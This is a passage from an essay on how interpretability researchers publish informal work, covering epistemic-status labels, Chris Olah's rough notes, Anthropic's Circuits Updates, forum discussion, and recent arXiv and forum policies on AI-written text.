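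The last objection is that labels get lost when people quote or cite a text. An author can't prevent this but can make it less likely. A tag in the title has a fair chance of appearing in a bibliography, though only one of the two papers citing the March note includes the tag. "Low confidence" is inside the sentence it qualifies, so anyone quoting that sentence has to include the label or visibly cut it. The opening warning is the easiest to lose, because someone who copies a paragraph from the middle of the note leaves it out without doing anything wrong.

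### Rewriting "low confidence"

Muehlhauser's advice can be tried out on the claim about competing neurons. The first difficulty is the word "sometimes". Strictly speaking, a single case in a single network would make the claim true, and Olah presumably didn't have low confidence in something so weak. A useful label has to say how often. Here is one possible version:

> I'm about 40% confident that this happens in at least a quarter of the groups of neurons in image networks that respond alike early in training. I base this on a general impression from studying finished networks, and I have no measurements from during training. I would change my mind if switching off the leading neuron halfway through training made no difference to what the others went on to detect.

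This is an illustration, not Olah's view. The numbers, the basis and the test are invented, because he gives none of them in the note.

Researchers could run this test on a small network. They would save copies of the network during training, find groups of neurons that respond to the same images, and note which neuron in each group detects those images best. They would then resume training from a saved copy with that neuron switched off. If the others had been moving away from those images because it was outperforming them, one of them should now keep responding to the images and replace it. If they all moved away anyway, competition wasn't the reason. Repeating this for many groups would show whether a quarter is about right.

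The new label is about thirty times as long as the old one, and writing it requires deciding exactly what the claim is. That would probably be too much trouble in the October note, because the claim is only an example supporting one of many analogies. It would be worth it if Olah wanted somebody to run the experiment.

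## How do rough notes compare with forum posts, lab updates and papers?

A researcher can publish a half-finished idea on a personal site, as Olah did in 2021, or on a forum. LessWrong and its sister site the Alignment Forum, which is for research on making AI systems do what people intend, take full posts and shorter "quick takes". Some laboratories publish informal updates. The researcher can also write a paper and put it on arXiv, which hosts papers without peer review, or submit it to a journal or conference.

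| | Personal site | Forum | Laboratory update | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Low | Low for a quick take, sometimes high for a post | Moderate | High |
| Delay | None | None for established users | Until the next issue | Days on arXiv, months with peer review |
| Checks before publication | Colleagues, if the author asks | The same, plus moderators for new users | Co-authors, sometimes an editor | Moderators on arXiv, reviewers elsewhere |
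| Checks after publication | Anyone interested | Commenters, sometimes a later review | Other research teams | Researchers who build on it |
| Where criticism appears | On other sites | Under the post | Mostly on other sites | In private reviews and later papers |
| Corrections | The author edits the page | Edits and comments | Edits or a later issue | A new version or an erratum |
| Credit | Few formal citations | Few formal citations, but recognition on the forum | Named authors, though people may credit the laboratory | Formal citations |

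Turning a forum post into a paper can take a surprising amount of work. Issa Rice once logged 89 hours converting a post into an arXiv paper, although the post had taken perhaps 20 hours to write. Rice's collaborator David Manheim thought the extra text, figures and citations were worth having, but not the scholarly style or the struggle with page margins. By the break-even rule, 89 hours of polishing for 200 readers has to save each of them about 27 minutes. That is a lot, but people usually write papers to reach new readers, and the rule doesn't count that benefit.

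Even then, arXiv may reject the result. Its moderators turned down Neel Nanda's grokking analysis when he submitted a PDF printed from his forum post, and again after he had it properly typeset, without giving a reason. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, accepted a paper version in 2023.

### Olah's informal notes at Anthropic

At Anthropic, Olah kept writing short texts but published them on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where the company's interpretability team also publishes its papers. In his 2022 note on interpretable bases, he compares a neural network to a compiled computer program. Nobody can test a large program on every possible input, so a programmer who wants to know how it works reads the code. The code makes sense only once the programmer works out which parts of the memory hold which variables. Olah argues that a network's weights are likewise meaningless until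 researchers split the activity those weights connect into parts that can be understood separately. He thinks finding those parts is arguably the central task of interpretability.

Olah calls the discussion "very informal", but says feedback from two colleagues, Nelson Elhage and Martin Wattenberg, greatly improved it. So an informal note may have had a more useful review than many papers get. But readers can't tell how thorough the feedback was or whether the two colleagues agreed with him.

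In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described what the team hoped to do if it could solve superposition. He says that nearly all the ideas had already appeared in the team's papers but were buried there, so he mostly quotes them. In this case the rough note came after the papers and reduced the research debt they had left.

The informal format also let him include personal preferences that would look odd in a paper. He thinks there is a significant chance that automating interpretability with AI will prove very important, but he would prefer humans to do the analysis if possible. One reason is that relying on an AI system to check whether AI systems are safe seems risky. The other is aesthetic, and he compares it to mathematicians' dislike of the computer proof of the four colour theorem, which no human can follow. Researchers rarely admit in papers that taste influences their team's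 choice of research, though this is useful for readers to know.

Olah says near the start of the note that everything in it is extremely speculative. At the end, after the arguments, he warns that mistakes are "very possible" and asks readers to treat the note like a colleague's informal ideas or an ordinary blog post.

The third note, *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), is partly about what counts as rigour. Olah and Jermyn complain that researchers in some interpretability papers define a metric and measure it very carefully but never establish that it tracks what they care about. In their own work, summary statistics made a technique called tanh-regularization look promising, and they didn't discover that they had been misled until they inspected individual features. A reviewer who asks for more numbers could make this problem worse.

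Olah and Jermyn suggest looking for patterns too complex to be noise or produced by the instrument, as when Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope. Such a picture is convincing even if Hooke also looked at hundreds of dull things. This test can show that a pattern is real, but not what it means. The dog-head picture from *Feature Visualization* would presumably have passed, but the neuron turned out to respond mainly to fur. They also say that it is very easy to fool oneself with qualitative work, so this kind of note especially needs critics.

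### The Circuits Updates

Since May 2023 the team has also published collections of short reports. In the first, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), the researchers explain that some items are early work they expect to write up properly, while others are minor points that will probably never become papers. They ask readers to treat the results as if a colleague had shared them for a few minutes at a lab meeting. The June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) repeats the request word for word.

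The team format makes it clearer who did what, because each item in the first issue has its own list of authors, from Olah alone to a group of seven. Co-authors can catch mistakes before publication, and the June 2026 report also has a named editor, Nick Turner. But readers can't tell whether anyone outside the company checked a result unless the authors say so.

In May 2023 the team reported "interesting, but inconclusive results" from trying to find features hidden by superposition. It said it was building the infrastructure for a systematic attempt using dictionary learning, the approach behind *Towards Monosemanticity*. Some early results suggested simple explanations of what the network was doing, but the researchers didn't yet know whether these were the fundamental truth about the network or just a convenient view that revealed some features and hid others.

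They also proposed a way to choose the number of features. Over many examples, the breakdown of the network's activity A into features is a product of two tables:

A ≈ S × D

D is the dictionary, and S holds the feature strengths for each example. A larger dictionary takes more information to describe, but it may allow a sparser S, which takes less. The researchers estimated how common each value in D and S was, counted a value with probability p as −log p of information, and added up the total. On artificial data, where they knew the true number of features, a dictionary of that size gave the best balance between low total information and accurate reconstruction. They wrote that a similar result in real data would be significant evidence of "real features".

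*Towards Monosemanticity* came out five months later, and its feature splitting makes it doubtful that a real model has one correct number of features. The team had also preferred standard dictionary learning in some respects, because sparse autoencoders were fragile and hard to tune, but the paper used a sparse autoencoder. So although the update was a poor guide to the final method, it gave other researchers a good record of what the team was unsure about while those choices were still open.

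Informal work can get proper credit, at least when the people who build on it are careful. Lee Sharkey and colleagues posted an interim report on sparse autoencoders on the Alignment Forum in December 2022, and Anthropic cites their work and thanks them for comments.

The June 2026 report concerns a practical problem with sparse autoencoders. They analyse one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so even a short conversation can produce thousands of active features to read. Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson instead averaged the network's activity over a whole turn of the conversation, meaning one message from the user or the model:

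x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

They then trained an autoencoder on these averages. As an illustration, if about 50 features are active at a time, a 400-token message gives 20,000 activations with the usual method and 50 with theirs. In one example, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest features from the usual method were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest from the new method was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

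To compare the methods, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to identify a message among ten from its features alone. It succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% with the usual ones, which often include specific phrases from the message. But when it judged which set described a message more completely, it preferred the averaged features 77% of the time. This is a reasonable trade for somebody who wants a summary of a long conversation. The preference is a language model's judgement, though, and the 77% doesn't show how much better the descriptions were.

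Anthropic refers readers to a full paper for the details, so this item is closer to a summary of finished work than to the uncertain plans of 2023. Both issues open with the same request, so readers have to work out for themselves how preliminary each result is.

Other laboratories also publish informally. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has posted progress updates on the Alignment Forum. In one from March 2025, the team reported disappointing results from sparse autoencoders and said it would give them lower priority. Journals and conferences are often less interested in results like that, but knowing about them can save other researchers months.

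### What a forum adds

A LessWrong post with the introduction to *Interpretability Dreams* brought the note to people who don't follow Anthropic's site and let them reply. One commenter linked emotion-related neurons in an image model to a guess about language models. Another mostly promoted a different approach to designing networks.

The LessWrong post also shows that a copy can contain errors. According to its subtitle, the note is about superposition and distributed representations, but the subtitle on Olah's own page is now "future goals for mechanistic interpretability", which fits the text much better. Olah may have had the wrong subtitle on his page at first and corrected it later.

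*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a post by Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019), is a better example of forum discussion. It summarised Olah's views on how interpretability could make advanced AI safer, and Olah confirmed in the comments that the summary was pretty accurate. He added that the people around *Distill* deserved much of the credit, and that Nick Cammarata had coined the term "microscope AI" for learning about the world by studying a model rather than letting it act. Wei Dai asked what it would mean for a human-readable version of a network to be faithful to it. Olah's colleague Gabriel Goh suggested, as a working test, that the readable version should be able to replace the original without reducing its accuracy.

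More than a year after the post, Daniel Filan reviewed it for LessWrong's annual look back at old posts. He pointed out that Go players had learned a lot from watching strong programs play, but as far as he knew, nobody had learned anything about Go from looking inside one. This was a good test of microscope AI. His review appears on the same page as the original claim, while readers of a journal article would probably have had to find a separate paper to see the criticism.

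But comments don't always supply the caveats readers need. Hubinger's post includes a graph in which networks become harder to understand as they grow more capable, then easier, then harder again. Olah later explained in a different thread that he had made the graph for a talk in about 2017 to illustrate a vague intuition, and that people shouldn't take it too seriously. Readers of the original post could easily miss this explanation.

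Olah has said that he isn't very active on these forums. In an exchange about induction heads, he said he would rather advance the discussion by writing more papers. He also mentioned that a bug in his code had led his team to misunderstand some attention heads in an earlier paper, and that a correction was on his list. Until he made it, people who read the paper but not the forum didn't know about the error.

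### Should safety researchers write papers?

David Krueger, an academic who works on AI safety, argued for papers in *Publish or perish* (2023). He had been urging researchers outside universities to publish in machine learning venues, and they replied that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. Krueger objected that they were missing people they didn't know, some of whom might have valuable expertise. He suggested funders should require work that academics can follow. More cynically, he added that not publishing protects researchers from competitors who might show their work is wrong or out of date.

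Several commenters on *Publish or perish* disagreed. An alignment researcher who also works on neuroscience wrote that getting results into a conference could cut the useful work some people do by half or more. He thought that blog posts and direct conversations had introduced far more neuroscientists to his ideas than papers would have. When he contacted an author after reading a published paper closely, the author sometimes told him that he might be the first person to read it that closely, apart from the referees and the author's circle. Others said that comments arrive much faster than peer review, and that anyone can read a forum post for free, so posting there hardly stops competitors from seeing the work.

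Manheim replied that this researcher was unusually good at contacting people, and that someone without a track record or a PhD would find it harder. He also thought that many people who believe they are making progress on a forum are repeating work they haven't heard of, and that reviewers would quickly notice this. Another commenter had shown forum posts to machine learning researchers and found that some couldn't tell whether the posts were wrong, because the claims weren't tied closely enough to mathematics or code.

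Both sides have a point, but about different authors. Olah can post a note on his own site and expect interpretability researchers to read it, so a journal would add little. A student with the same idea may need a paper to get anyone's attention. Distill's editors favoured self-publication, but acknowledged that journal review gives feedback to junior researchers who may not get it elsewhere, and that hiding authors' names may make review fairer. They also warned that an article on one person's or organisation's blog can seem to belong to them, which makes co-authors from elsewhere less comfortable. They suggested giving such an article its own website.

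Manheim recommends starting with arXiv, which has many of the benefits of a paper without the delays of peer review, though this was easier to do in 2023 than it is now.

### When polish becomes cheap

ArXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026) announced new submission limits in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explaining that AI tools have removed the practical limit on how fast people can write papers. Since 1 October, each researcher may submit up to two papers a month and have up to three under consideration at once (Gault, 2026). Olah is an author of all eight research items in the May 2023 update, so submitting them separately would now take him four months.

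In late 2025, arXiv's computer science section had already stopped taking position papers and review articles unless they had passed peer review elsewhere. According to The Decoder, such papers had never officially been an accepted type, but moderators used to let some in. *Interpretability Dreams* would probably count as a position paper, so an unknown author now has even fewer places to publish a similar note. Authors also risk a year's suspension if they leave obvious AI errors in a paper, such as references to papers that don't exist, according to CERN Courier (2026).

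The scientist Avasthi (2026) objected that the October limit ties the pace of science to volunteer moderators' available time, and that even rejected papers count towards it. She opened her post by disclosing that she had "ranted to Claude", let it organise her complaints, and then revised the draft where she disagreed. Her objection is fair to productive researchers, but somebody has to read the submissions, and careful authors were waiting days or weeks because a few people were sending so many poor papers. The limit didn't reduce submissions at first. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported a record 42,152 in October, though one month is too short to judge the limit by.

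In early 2026, the moderators of the forum LessWrong announced stricter rules for AI-written text. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* had let authors put AI text of any quality in a labelled, collapsible section if the post made sense without it. *New LessWrong editor also an update to our LLM policy* requires text written by a language model to go in a marked block, and the site now automatically rejects posts that score too high on an AI detector, even from established users. The moderators explain that readers treat a post as evidence of what its author believes. A model that edits a draft may add or remove qualifiers without the author noticing, and then the author can't explain why the post sounds so confident. This matters for epistemic status labels too, since a model could easily change "I suspect" to "it is clear that".

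The EA Forum, a site for people interested in effective altruism, tried asking authors to disclose their use of AI. Some disclosed harmless uses, while others posted low-effort AI text and claimed they had edited it heavily. According to *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (Tremlett and Francis, 2026), by July 2026 the site had switched to scanning and labelling every post automatically, though it doesn't label quick takes or comments. Olah had no obvious reason to exaggerate in the warnings on his rough notes, but authors who want to hide how little work they did can't be trusted to write their own labels.

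Cheap polish also makes it harder to judge a text by its appearance. Seeing that a text is polished should change a reader's odds that the author took care over the content as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(polished | careful) / P(polished | careless)

Suppose that careful authors used to polish 80% of their texts and careless ones 10%. Polish then made care eight times as likely relative to carelessness. If AI raises the figures to 95% and 80%, the factor falls to about 1.2, and readers learn almost nothing from polish. (All four percentages are invented.)

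AI also weakens Olah's reason for skipping the polish. If it cuts the work from 50 hours to one, polishing a note for 200 readers is worthwhile if it saves each of them 18 seconds. But AI helps more with spelling, sentences and layout than with working out how to explain an idea. One LessWrong author, commenting on the new rules, described dictating posts and having Claude clean up the transcripts. The author was happy with the results after finishing two-thirds of a long series, but later reread the posts and found them basically useless to anyone who didn't already understand the subject. The author kept the transcripts as an outline and rewrote nearly every sentence by hand.
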